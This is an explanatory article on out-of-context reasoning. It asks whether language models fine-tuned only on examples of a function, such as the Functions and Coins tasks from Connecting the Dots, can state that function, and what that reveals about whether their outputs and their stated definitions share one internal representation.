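# Can a language model put into words a function it learned only from examples, and what does that show about how it stores what it learns?

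## The question, and the background needed to follow it

A large language model can sometimes define a function after training that showed it only the function's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model trains on thousands of short Python programs, each of which imports a function `f` and prints its value at one number. One program ends with `print(f(19))`, and the correct reply is 6. No program contains the body of `f`. When later asked what `f` computes, the model answers `lambda x: x // 3`, Python for "divide by three and round down". The example comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, which used random strings such as "rkadzu" in place of `f`.

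The answer is surprising because the model was never trained to define the function. Each training step rewarded one correct output. A model that had memorised a table of inputs and outputs would have received the same reward, and so would a model that divides by three but has no way to say so. People often follow rules they can't state. Most English speakers put the adjectives in "big red ball" in the right order, but few can explain the rule. So when a model does produce the definition, the question is what must be happening inside it to make that possible.

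### How a language model works

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a very low one to "of". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer string. The replies `6` and `lambda x: x // 3` are both likely continuations of a prompt, produced in this way.

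Developers first train a model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. This teaches the model more than grammar, since it needs some arithmetic, for example, to predict the word after "The square root of 4 is". By the time developers introduce `f`, the model can already divide whole numbers and write Python, but it has not yet linked either skill to the name `f`.

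Training changes the model's parameters, most of which are weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. The parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt, and they exist only while the model is processing that prompt. A forward pass is one pass of computation from the input tokens to a prediction.

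Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with a shared workspace running through them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this workspace the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps one long vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a code for the token itself. Every layer reads from it, computes an update, and adds the update back in. If *x*ₗ is the vector that enters layer *l*, and *u*ₗ is the update, then the next layer receives

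*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *u*ₗ

and the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The stream does no computing of its own. What a layer writes into it stays there until some later layer cancels it, so an early layer can leave information that a much later one picks up. A component called attention copies information between positions, for instance from the token `f` to the place where the answer is about to appear.

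The question "What function does `f` compute?" shares almost nothing with the training programs. The import line and the standing instructions appear in both, but they have the same form for every function in the experiment, so only the name identifies which function is being asked about. The model's choice of `x // 3` over `x + 14` must therefore depend on the name.

### Two ways to learn from examples

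Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small, specific dataset. It updates either all the model's weights or, to save computing resources, only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, while the original weights stay frozen. When someone later asks the model about `f`, the training examples are not in the prompt, and only their effect on the weights remains.

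In-context learning does not change the model's weights. A user puts the examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The examples must all fit in the prompt, and nothing carries over to the next conversation, a drawback that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as forgetfulness. The model's ability to state a rule is easier to explain here than after fine-tuning, because it can attend to the examples as it writes, while a fine-tuned model no longer has access to them.

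### Concepts as directions

Researchers who look inside a model usually hope to find a representation, meaning a pattern of internal activity that stands for something and that later computation uses. The common working assumption is that representations are directions in the vector space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to an old finding about word vectors, in which one and the same step leads from male words to female ones:

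emb("queen") ≈ emb("king") + *v*

Here emb is the vector for a word and *v* is a fixed "male to female" vector. If a model represents concepts as vectors like this, a researcher can detect a concept by measuring how far an activation points along its vector, and can push the model towards the concept by adding that vector, called a steering vector, to the activation.

The strong form of the assumption, that every concept is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect cases in which models arrange a concept in some other shape. Days of the week lie on a circle, and in several models the numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The weaker claim, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the result of a search depends heavily on exactly what the researcher looks for. One team tried to read the board position from the activations of an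 existing small model trained on records of Othello games. A simple linear detector was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it was used to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99 percent of the time when it was used to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model's activations encoded the pieces by player rather than by colour. Somebody looking for "divide by three" inside a model could likewise miss it by searching for the wrong description, and the spiral is a reason not to assume that an arithmetical rule is a single direction.

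### Out-of-context reasoning

Putting into words a function learned only from examples is one case of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by one of the researchers behind the original experiment, defines this as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning doesn't appear in the text the model is working with. For example, suppose a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and must answer immediately. If it replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts within a forward pass, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year. If it writes out the year first, the reasoning is in context.

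With `f`, it is less clear where the reasoning happens. Evans suggests that some of it could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit the data. Evans also concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or recalled a memorised answer, so they choose cases where memorisation is unlikely. A random codename like "rkadzu" makes it unlikely because no web page explains what "rkadzu" computes.

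Evans credits Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) with the first definition of out-of-context reasoning, in *Taken out of context*. They say a model reasons out of context when a training document influences its answer to a prompt and the link between the two takes real understanding to see. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots ("The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions") and then tested whether a model playing Pangolin would answer in German, though no training text showed it doing so. Repeating each description hundreds of times had almost no effect. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the largest model carried out the described tasks 17 percent of the time, against about 2 percent without training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, uses the term similarly, for a task in which a model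 trains on *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* and then has to judge whether *a* < *c*.

In both of these experiments, the training text states the premises outright. In the function case, the model gets only examples of the behaviour and has to describe it, which is the reverse of Pangolin, where it got a description and had to produce the behaviour.

Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. Let *z* be a hidden value from some set *Z* of possibilities. A process φ_T generates training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ from *z*, and another process φ_E generates test questions *Q* from the same *z*. The model trains on the documents and then answers the questions with none of the documents in its prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and doing well on them must require having learned *z* in training. In the opening example, *z* is the function "divide by three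 and round down", each document gives one input and its output, and *Q* includes the definition question. In a related experiment, *z* was the identity of a city called only "City 50337", the documents gave its distances to other cities, and the questions asked, among other things, which country it was in.

No single document determines *z*. The value *f*(19) = 6 fits division by three, but it also fits "subtract 13" and "take the remainder on dividing by 13". A second value, *f*(20) = 6, rules out both alternatives, though infinitely many stranger rules still fit. The evidence for the rule is spread over many training examples, and the model never has two of them together in its context when it answers.

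### Computing, stating, and doing both from one source

The phrase "picked up *z*" can mean that the model computes the function, giving correct outputs for inputs it did not train on. It can also mean that the model states the function when asked to define it. In a stronger sense, it can mean that the model does both, and that its statement comes from the same internal state that produces its outputs.

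A language model can predict a function's outputs more accurately than it can state the function. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models prompts with 100 or 200 labelled examples, each with seven or eight attributes. A hidden rule about a few of those attributes determined the label. The models predicted the labels of new cases with 67 to 83 percent accuracy. When they were asked to state the rule, the labels it implied for the same cases were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. The models tended to list nearly every attribute as relevant, and they never named exactly the right set. They did much better when the prompt supplied the correct rule, so trouble applying rules doesn't explain the gap.

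A model can also state rules correctly but fail to make predictions from them. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model only to state rules, the share it recovered rose from zero to 96 percent, but its prediction accuracy fell from 64 percent to chance. Training on both tasks together raised accuracy on each to at least 97 percent.

These models had their examples in the prompt, so the results don't carry over directly to a fine-tuned model and its codename. The results also don't prove that a model stores what it uses to predict outputs separately from what it uses to state the rule. A model with 70 percent accuracy may never have learned the rule, since it might reach that accuracy by comparing new cases with similar old ones. The drop to chance could be ordinary damage from narrow training. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer from a model's correct outputs that it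 could state the rule.

Whether the model's outputs and its written definition have a common source is harder to establish, because different internal arrangements can produce identical behaviour. Fine-tuning may make the name `f` activate an internal state that represents division by three, which the layers that compute numbers and the layers that write definitions both use. Or it may build a procedure for computing the outputs and a separate association between `f` and the string `x // 3`. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the outputs and the definition change together.

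### What "stored" could mean

Talk of how a model stores a function conflates two things. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the weights. The representation of the function, if there is one, is a pattern of activations that those weights produce each time the function's name appears. A description of either the weight change or the activation pattern still leaves open where it is, what format it is in, and which other computations can use it.

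Neuroscience has long distinguished between having information and having it in a usable format. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the retina as an example. Its output contains the information that the object ahead is a cat, but in a form so tangled that the brain has to process it much further before anything can act on it. They also distinguish a usable format from actual use, since a state can be easy to read and still have no effect on what the system does. Some researchers won't call a state a representation unless the system uses it. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that the activity carry information about a property and that the system use this information for a given task. The 2025 paper objects that tying representation to a task costs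 generality. For the present question, the tie is helpful because it allows for a model that represents "divide by three" when printing numbers but not when writing definitions.

Where a model stores knowledge can matter as much as the format it stores it in. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts, such as that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. One seven-billion-parameter model recalled 99.6 percent of the single facts but answered only 12.4 percent of the combined questions correctly. The researchers then copied the activations at the name in the question from one layer into another layer of the same model and continued the computation from there. Accuracy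 on the combined questions rose to 50.4 percent, although they had added no information. They chose the most effective layers after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper limit on what moving the activations can recover, not a working repair. The increase suggests that much of the knowledge was present in the model, but at a layer where the computation that needed it didn't use it.

At the other extreme, many computations can use the same internal state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude can use a single internal "France" pattern to answer questions about the country's capital, currency and continent. A function learned through fine-tuning could fall anywhere between these extremes. A model might always give *f*(19) = 6 yet be unable to describe `f`, simply because the trace of the rule appears only after the layers that would put it into words.

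## An experiment in which a model defines a function it was trained only to compute

After fine-tuning on programs and their outputs, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, could often write down the function it had learned. This was true for most of the simple functions that researchers tried. *Connecting the Dots* describes five experiments of this general kind, and the `x // 3` example comes from the one named Functions. GPT-3.5 is weak by 2026 standards, but Evans still uses this experiment to illustrate how a model can learn a function inductively.

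### What the model saw in training

The experiment used 19 functions on whole numbers. For eleven of them, the model saw only single outputs: the function that returns its input unchanged, *x* + 5, *x* − 1, −*x*, 3*x*, *x* // 3, *x* mod 2 (the remainder on dividing by 2), 3*x*/2, 7*x*/4, and two functions that return True or False, which test whether *x* is at least 3 and whether *x* is even. The other eight also appeared inside longer calculations: *x* + 14, *x* − 11, 4*x*, *x* // 4, *x* mod 3, 3*x* + 2, −5*x* + 3, and the larger of *x* and −2.

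Each function had a codename of six random lowercase letters. One training program was:

```python
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The correct reply was −19 because `kwoats` stood for `x // 4`. Dividing −75 by 4 gives −18.75, which Python's `//` operator rounds down to −19. The program also imported `adarnq` but never used it. The layout varied between programs to keep the model from fitting to one template. Every prompt began with an instruction to act as a Python interpreter and reply with the exact output of the code.

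The model went through 96,000 training examples once, with inputs from −99 to 98. About half the examples were single outputs like the one above, an average of roughly 13 for each function at each input. The model therefore saw nearly the whole table of values many times, and could have got `kwoats(-75)` right from memory alone.

The other half of the examples used only the eight functions in the second group. A program might add a number to a function's output, add or subtract the outputs of two functions, or feed the output of one into another. One program computed `ckhtts(klmyfm(5))`, and the correct reply was 8, because `klmyfm` returned the remainder after division by 3 and `ckhtts` multiplied by 4.

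The researchers added these calculations because they also wanted to test whether the model could combine functions, which was too hard for it without training on combinations. The usual description of the experiment, in which the model is trained only on inputs and outputs of single functions, leaves these calculations out. Still, none of the 96,000 examples included a request for a definition, and the eleven functions in the first group never appeared in a calculation with another function.

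Practice with the eight may have changed how the model handled every codename, and this may have helped it define the other eleven. Treutlein and colleagues report no run without the calculations, so we can't tell from the Functions results whether this happened. But such practice isn't necessary in general, because the model named the hidden city 56 percent of the time in the "City 50337" experiment, which involved none.

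The researchers fine-tuned ten models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, each with new codenames and new training data. The new names guard against a random string happening to suggest its function. A drawback of the service is that outside users can't see the model's weights or find out exactly how OpenAI updates them.

### The questions and how the researchers graded them

After training, the researchers asked each model several kinds of questions. In most of them, the prompt first imported the function by its codename.

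| Test | What the model had to give | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Python code for what `gtipfi` computes | `lambda n: 3 * n + 2` |
| Choice of code | The right one of five Python definitions of `yznxmy` | `lambda n: n + 14` |
| Choice of description | The right one of five English descriptions of `elfvoc` | True if the input is at least 3, otherwise False |
| Choice of class | The kind of function that `zxzlok` is | Identity |
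| Choice of codename | The one of five codenames that stands for `lambda n: n + 5` | `dhfsso` |
| Inversion | A number *n* for which `qwyxbb(n)` is −76 | −75 |
| Output type | Whether `iguwcb` returns True or False, a decimal or a whole number | A decimal |
| Combination | The result of applying one function to another's output, or of adding or subtracting two outputs | A number |

Some of these tests are much easier to pass from memory than others. A model that had memorised the table of values could answer the question about output types, because it would have seen what type of output each codename returns. It could also combine two functions by looking up one value and then another.

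A memorised table of inputs and outputs should have been of little use for inverting a function, which means finding an input that gives a stated output. The models had only ever seen the input before the output, and language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple and the model already learned in pretraining how to invert them. A few of the functions, though, take hardly any knowledge to invert, because the graders accepted every input that gives the stated output. If the function tests whether a number is even, half of all whole numbers are correct answers.

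The definition question is the hardest to pass by a shortcut. The model had to reply with only a lambda expression, Python's one-line notation for a function. The researchers then ran the code on a range of inputs to check whether it implemented the right function. For tripling, `n + n + n` counts as correct and `n * 3 + 1` as wrong, with no partial credit. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the model's probabilities and recorded the share that were correct, so a score of 65 percent for a function means that about two in three of the sampled definitions were right.

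A model that answered `lambda x: x + 14` to every definition question would be right about one function in 19 without having learned anything about the codenames. Comparing it with a model that had no fine-tuning would not expose this, because such a model often refuses to say what a meaningless string computes and so scores artificially low. The researchers instead shuffled the codenames. For a given target definition, such as *x* + 14, they asked the fine-tuned model about other functions' codenames and measured how often it still answered *x* + 14.

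The arithmetic is short. Write *p*(*i* | *j*) for the probability that the model gives a correct definition of function *i* when the question is about the codename of function *j*. The model's score is the average over the 19 matching pairs,

*S* = (1/19) Σᵢ *p*(*i* | *i*)

and the baseline is the average over all the mismatched ones,

*B* = (1/(19 × 18)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *p*(*i* | *j*)

Suppose every answer defines one of the 19 functions. Any probability not on the right function then falls on the 18 wrong ones, so *B* = (1 − *S*)/18. A model that ignores the codename has *S* = *B*, so *S* = 1/19, or about 5 percent. If some answers define none of the 19 functions, the baseline drops below 1/19 and becomes easier to beat. The comparison also works for one function at a time. A model that tends to answer `lambda x: x` will have a high baseline for the identity function, so its success on that function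 is weaker evidence that it learned the codename's meaning.

### Which functions the model could define

For most of the simple functions, GPT-3.5 gave correct definitions far more often than guessing would. It struggled with the affine functions, which multiply the input by one number and then add another. Both affine functions, 3*x* + 2 and −5*x* + 3, were in the group that had extra practice in calculations, so that practice was evidently not enough to make a function easy to define. The grading rule also counts a definition as wrong if either of its two constants is wrong.

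The models also beat the baseline at inverting functions, matching definitions to codenames and naming output types. They were weak at combining functions, though the researchers had kept the inputs between −15 and 14 to make combining easier. On functions that had appeared in training only as single outputs, the models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when adding or subtracting two outputs. The 6-point gain is statistically significant but small for a model that can define many of the same functions. To apply one function to another's output, the model has to work out an intermediate number without writing it down, then apply the second function to that number.

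The average also hides a large difference between two very similar functions. The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of success with *x* + 5, even though they had the same kind and amount of training on both. Their wrong answers for *x* + 5 were often *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't put the right number into words.

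Treutlein and colleagues offer three guesses about the cause. The first is that something in the pretraining data, the way the model splits text into tokens, or the other functions in the set may make this particular constant hard to state. The second is that the codenames may cause the problem. With a name like `pyalvt`, the model sometimes replied with the kind of text Python prints for a function object, `<function pyalvt at 0x…>`, as if it were running a program instead of answering a question. The third is noise, since results for single functions might differ in another set of runs.

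The codenames can't explain much. Each of the ten runs used new ones, so *x* + 5 would have needed a confusing name nearly every time, and an answer like *x* + 2 doesn't look like this kind of confusion. A gap this large over ten runs is also hard to attribute to chance, although the most surprising pair among 19 functions will look surprising even if the differences are only noise. That leaves the first guess, which so far only suggests places to look. All ten runs used the same 19 functions, so if *x* + 14, for instance, somehow interfered with *x* + 5, it would have done so every time. Runs with a different set of functions might show whether this happened, but more runs with the same set would not.

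Guessing common constants could explain the 65 percent, but not the results of the whole experiment. The model may have learned only the direction in which each of the two functions changes its input and that the change is small, then filled in a constant that is common in ordinary code. Programmers subtract 1 far more often than they add 5, so this method would tend to get the first function right and the second wrong. The shuffled baseline would only partly detect such guessing, because most of the other codenames stand for functions that subtract nothing. However, models trained on a second set of functions, with constants of up to about a thousand, could define even *x* + 883, and nothing in ordinary code would make 883 a likely guess.

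### Whether the model finds the rule in training or on the spot

A model could produce a correct definition in two ways. Fine-tuning might turn the examples into a representation of "divide by three", which the model then puts into words. Or it might store only the examples, in which case the model would recall some of them when asked about the codename, find a rule that fits, and write it down. That would be in-context learning with examples recalled from memory, and it would tell us little about how fine-tuning stores a function, because no function would have been stored.

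Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. They put 10, 100 or 200 of the single-output programs and their results in the prompt, then asked the same questions. The examples all concerned the function or functions in the question, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It did better than the baseline on every Functions test but worse overall than the fine-tuned models. Its predictions of outputs improved slightly between 10 and 100 examples and then levelled off, while its performance on the other tests stayed roughly the same throughout.

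They argue that a model which works out the definition of `f` only when asked has to recall examples of `f` and find the rule behind them, all in the little computation it does before answering. Putting the examples in the prompt removes the need to recall them. If a model given this help still does worse than the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be working out the definition from recalled examples. They conclude that models probably learn the hidden values during fine-tuning.

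This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker for functions than for the other tasks. In-context learning essentially failed on the cities, the biased coins and the parity problems, so the model couldn't find those answers on the spot, whereas it had some ability to do so with the functions. The conclusion about functions therefore rests only on the size of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and the researchers measured the two under different conditions. They prompted a later release of GPT-3.5 because the one they had fine-tuned couldn't fit 200 examples. They made no special effort to optimize in-context learning, since they had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. A fine-tuned model had also seen about 5,000 examples relevant to any one question, though this difference probably matters least, since 200 examples in the prompt worked no better than 10.

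Fine-tuning also trained the models extensively on these particular programs, which could have made them better at finding such rules, apart from what they learned about any one codename. A closer comparison would put examples of a twentieth function in the prompt of a model already fine-tuned on the 19 and ask it for a definition. If it defined the new function as reliably as the old ones, the recall explanation would be much harder to dismiss. The in-context tests in *Connecting the Dots* don't include this comparison.

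In contrast, GPT-3.5 composed functions better from examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because 200 examples did not help much more than 10, even though a longer prompt is more likely to contain the values a question needs. Fine-tuning may have left the functions in a form that was good enough for definitions but less good for passing a result from one function to the next. Similarly, the model in the protein experiment could recall two facts separately but seldom combined them.

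The argument also depends on GPT-3.5 being poor at reasoning it doesn't write down, and newer models are better at this. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* measured how well models answer questions like the one about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize without writing down any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions correctly, while the post gives 9.7 percent for the older GPT-4. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

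Finding a rule in a dozen recalled examples differs from following a chain of facts. The model might recall the examples in parallel and would then have to compare them all, so we can't infer from the scores on chains of facts how well a current model would find the rule. The scores do weaken any argument that a 2026 model can't do something without writing out its reasoning because GPT-3.5 couldn't.

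By contrast, models still have trouble with what they learn from a prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that open-weight models struggle to use new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their activations encode those meanings. The strongest closed reasoning models weren't reliable either. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) is closer to the Functions task. A model sees a few points of an unknown function and has to predict its value elsewhere. The predictions could follow a straight line or a steady rise even when the model couldn't reliably describe that trend in words.

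If a model often can't describe a rule even when it predicts well from examples in its context, a fine-tuned model seems less likely to work out its description from remembered examples. But the ability to state a rule is sometimes more closely related to performance. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on text games with hidden rules, and those that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some of the models' success may have come from retrieving similar cases they had already seen, which is the possibility the comparison with in-context learning was meant to exclude.

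### Reruns on other models

The original evidence from the Functions task comes only from GPT-3.5. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4 on their other four tasks, where it did better than GPT-3.5, but they skipped Functions to save money. They tested Meta's Llama 3 only on the parity problems.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, later ran the Functions task on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model whose weights are public. When they fine-tuned it in a common way, by training LoRA adapters in all of its layers, the model showed almost no ability to describe the function. Training an adapter in just one layer worked far better. For 3*x* + 2, accuracy was high across a range of early and middle layers and highest at layer 2. They think the smaller, single-layer adapter probably did better because it was less able to overfit, that is,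 to fit the training examples in ways that don't help elsewhere.

The function 3*x* + 2 is one of the two that were hard for GPT-3.5, but Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model's most probable token was right, which is an easier standard than a complete definition that has to run. Their result therefore doesn't show that Gemma is better at this. The rerun does show that the result depends heavily on the training method. If they had tried only the adapters in every layer, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemma couldn't describe its functions. A failure on some other model is therefore weak evidence until somebody has varied the training.

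The same study offers more direct evidence on where the inference takes place. Wang and colleagues also froze all of Gemma's weights and trained a single steering vector, added only at the codename's tokens, and the model could again describe the function. It is hard to see how the model could then be recalling training examples, because although one vector might in principle hold many numbers, the frozen layers had never learned to extract a table of examples from it. For Gemma, at least, training itself seems to find a vector that the rest of the model can already treat as the function. It is less certain that fine-tuning did the same to GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's service may have changed far more of the model than one vector.

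In the March 2026 version of the primer, Evans lists three later works next to *Connecting the Dots*, but only the Gemma study reruns the Functions task. No one appears to have published a run of all 19 functions on any of the leading models of 2026. Such a model might well define the affine functions easily, or still answer *x* + 2 when the function is *x* + 5.

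## Whether the stated definition matches what the model computes

Under the one-state hypothesis, the codename activates a single internal state that the model uses both to compute the function and to define it. Under the two-state hypothesis, the codename activates one state that drives the outputs and another that drives the definition, and training on outputs happens to shape both. No training example rewards the second state, so it would have to improve as a side effect. For instance, an update that makes the codename act like "divide by three" in one layer might do the same in another.

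When training goes well, the two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. They differ in what they predict when the model makes a mistake.

### What the mistakes should look like

Write *f* for the true function, *g* for the function that the model's outputs follow, and *h* for the function it writes down. On the one-state hypothesis, both depend on a state *s*:

*g* = C(*s*) and *h* = W(*s*)

Here C is how the model computes with the state, and W is how it puts the state into words. If the outputs and the definition both come from *s*, and *s* is wrong, they should be wrong in the same way. On the two-state hypothesis, *g* = C(*s*₁) and *h* = W(*s*₂), so a mistake in *s*₂ need not affect the outputs.

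One of the 19 functions is *f*(*x*) = 1.75*x*, which gives 70 at *x* = 40. A model that writes `lambda x: x * 3.5` has stated a rule that gives 140 for the same input.

| Output at 40 | Definition | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.75*x* | Either hypothesis |
| 140 | 3.5*x* | One state, which holds the wrong multiplier |
| 70 | 3.5*x* | Two states, or one correct state and a failure in writing it down |
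| 72 | 1.75*x* | Either hypothesis, with a slip in the arithmetic |

A right output with a wrong definition doesn't establish that the model stores the function in two states, because a model with one state could compute the output correctly (C) and fail only at putting the function into words (W). The model practised C thousands of times in training and never practised W, so W is more likely to fail. An unusual error that appears in both the output and the definition is stronger evidence, in this case for one state, because two separate states would be unlikely to contain the same error.

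The input 40 is also a poor test because it lies inside the training range of −99 to 98, where the model could output 70 from a memorised table. At 160, which is outside the range, the true rule gives 280 and the stated one gives 560. A model that outputs 280 must have learned something more general than a table.

### A follow-up on the Functions models

*Connecting the Dots* reports that models learned to predict a function's outputs much more reliably than they learned to answer questions about its definition. In one task, Mixture of Functions, each training prompt showed three inputs and their outputs for one function, which was drawn at random from a hidden pair. GPT-3.5 matched the training distribution almost perfectly. But when it had to pick the hidden pair from a list of five functions, it did poorly, although it beat the baseline.

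Both hypotheses predict such a gap, since under either one the model is trained only to produce outputs. Whether a model that predicts a given function well also tends to define it well is more informative. One member of the team checked this after the paper came out by comparing, for each fine-tuned model and each function, accuracy on inputs outside the training range with accuracy on the definition question. The correlation was about 0.16. Squaring it gives 0.026, so differences in one score accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in the other.

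This relation is weak and not very certain. If the 190 points (ten models, 19 functions each) were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.30. The real uncertainty is larger because all ten models learned the same functions.

It is tempting to read 0.16 as evidence for two states, but a single state could produce it too. Suppose that the state is correct for 95 percent of the points, that a correct state leads to right outputs 90 percent of the time and to a right definition 50 percent of the time, and that slips in computing and in writing are independent. Suppose too that a wrong state always spoils both. If each point simply passes or fails each test, then

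P(outputs right) = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

P(definition right) = 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

P(both right) = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4275

and the correlation between passing one test and passing the other comes to about 0.12. Everything in this invented model flows from one state, yet the correlation is lower than the measured one. If the state were correct only half the time, the same calculation would give 0.52. The correlation therefore depends mostly on how often the state itself goes wrong, and with thousands of clean examples of simple functions, that may have been seldom.

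Ceiling effects also make a relation harder to detect. Some combinations of model and function had perfect accuracy outside the training range, and among these, accuracy can't vary with the definition score. Sampling noise probably matters less. The paper's test of inputs outside the training range used 1,000 prompts, or about 53 per function. If the follow-up used a test of that size, chance would move a typical score by about five percentage points, which could hide a strong relation only if the true scores hardly differed.

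A high correlation would also have been ambiguous. Tripling a number is common in code and easy arithmetic, so a model might compute and define it easily even if the two abilities relied on unconnected states. In practice, a correlation of 0.16 means that a model's accuracy on new inputs is a poor guide to whether it can define the function.

In a more direct test, the same researcher compared the model's outputs with its own definitions. The test covered one model and one function, 1.75*x*, chosen because the model's accuracy on it was imperfect outside the training range, at 82 percent. The model did well inside the range and went wrong mainly on inputs below it. Among 21 of its answers to the definition question, six were the text that Python prints for a function object, three were blank and one was the bare number 2.25. The other eleven all multiplied the input by a constant, but never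 by 1.75. The constant was 3.5 three times, 2 three times, and 1.5, 2.8, 7, 15.23 and 15.72 once each.

When the researcher scored the outputs against these definitions, the outputs fit far worse than they did against the true rule. This was unavoidable, because 1.75*x* and 3.5*x* differ for any input other than zero, so if 82 percent of the outputs follow the true rule, at most 18 percent can follow a wrong one. In plots for various functions, the errors looked to the researcher more like noise or slips in calculation than the result of a wrong multiplier.

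For this model and this function, a single state did not hold "3.5" and supply it to both the arithmetic and the definition, so the simplest one-state explanation is false. A single state could still have held 1.75 if the model could multiply by it but not write it down. The wrong constants suggest something like this. The experiment's code for the function was `n * 7 / 4`. Keeping the 7 but changing or dropping the divisor could give 3.5 or 7, while 1.5 and 2 are the nearest round multipliers. But 15.23 fits neither pattern, and eleven formulas are too few to support a conclusion. The definitions could also have come from a second, vaguer state that held "multiply by a bit more than one". The incomplete answers to *x* + 5, such as *x* + 2, fit either explanation.

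### Coins that the model learned wrongly

To separate the hypotheses, we need a model that has learned something false and acts on it consistently. The Functions task rarely produces such a model, because examples soon contradict a wrong rule. The Coins task in *Connecting the Dots* produced several by accident.

In this task the models learned about four imaginary coins with names such as KLS. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70 percent of the time for half the models and 80 percent for the others. Each training example was a short Python program whose output depended on one flip. It might print H or T, or report whether a bet had succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4, with 1,500 examples per coin.

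No single flip says much about whether a coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8, where the bias is the probability of heads. In *n* flips, the expected number of heads is 0.7*n* or 0.8*n*, a difference of 0.1*n*. The standard deviations are √(0.7 × 0.3 × *n*) ≈ 0.458√*n* and √(0.8 × 0.2 × *n*) = 0.4√*n*. To be right 90 percent of the time, a cut-off between the two has to lie about 1.28 standard deviations from each expected number, so

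0.1*n* ≈ 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √*n*

which gives an *n* of about 121. An exact calculation by Treutlein and colleagues gives 122, and 200 for 95 percent accuracy. A model that can tell the two biases apart has therefore combined evidence from more than a hundred separate examples.

The models did combine it, but they overshot. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, all of them gave heads a probability above 0.9. Averaged over the training tasks, a true 0.7 became about 0.82 and a true 0.8 became about 0.97. The training objective can't explain this. It penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a model that predicts heads with probability *q* for the 0.8 coin has an average penalty of

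−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. At *q* = 0.97 it is about 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 the model would get by treating the coin as fair. The researchers don't know what causes the exaggeration. They suggest it may come from OpenAI's earlier training on human ratings, which can make a model's probabilities more extreme, or from an undisclosed step in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

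Whatever the cause, these models computed one bias after seeing evidence for another. If the outputs and the statement come from the same state, the bias stated by a model trained on the 0.8 coin should be near 0.97. If the statement comes from a separate state, the stated bias could be 0.8 or any other value.

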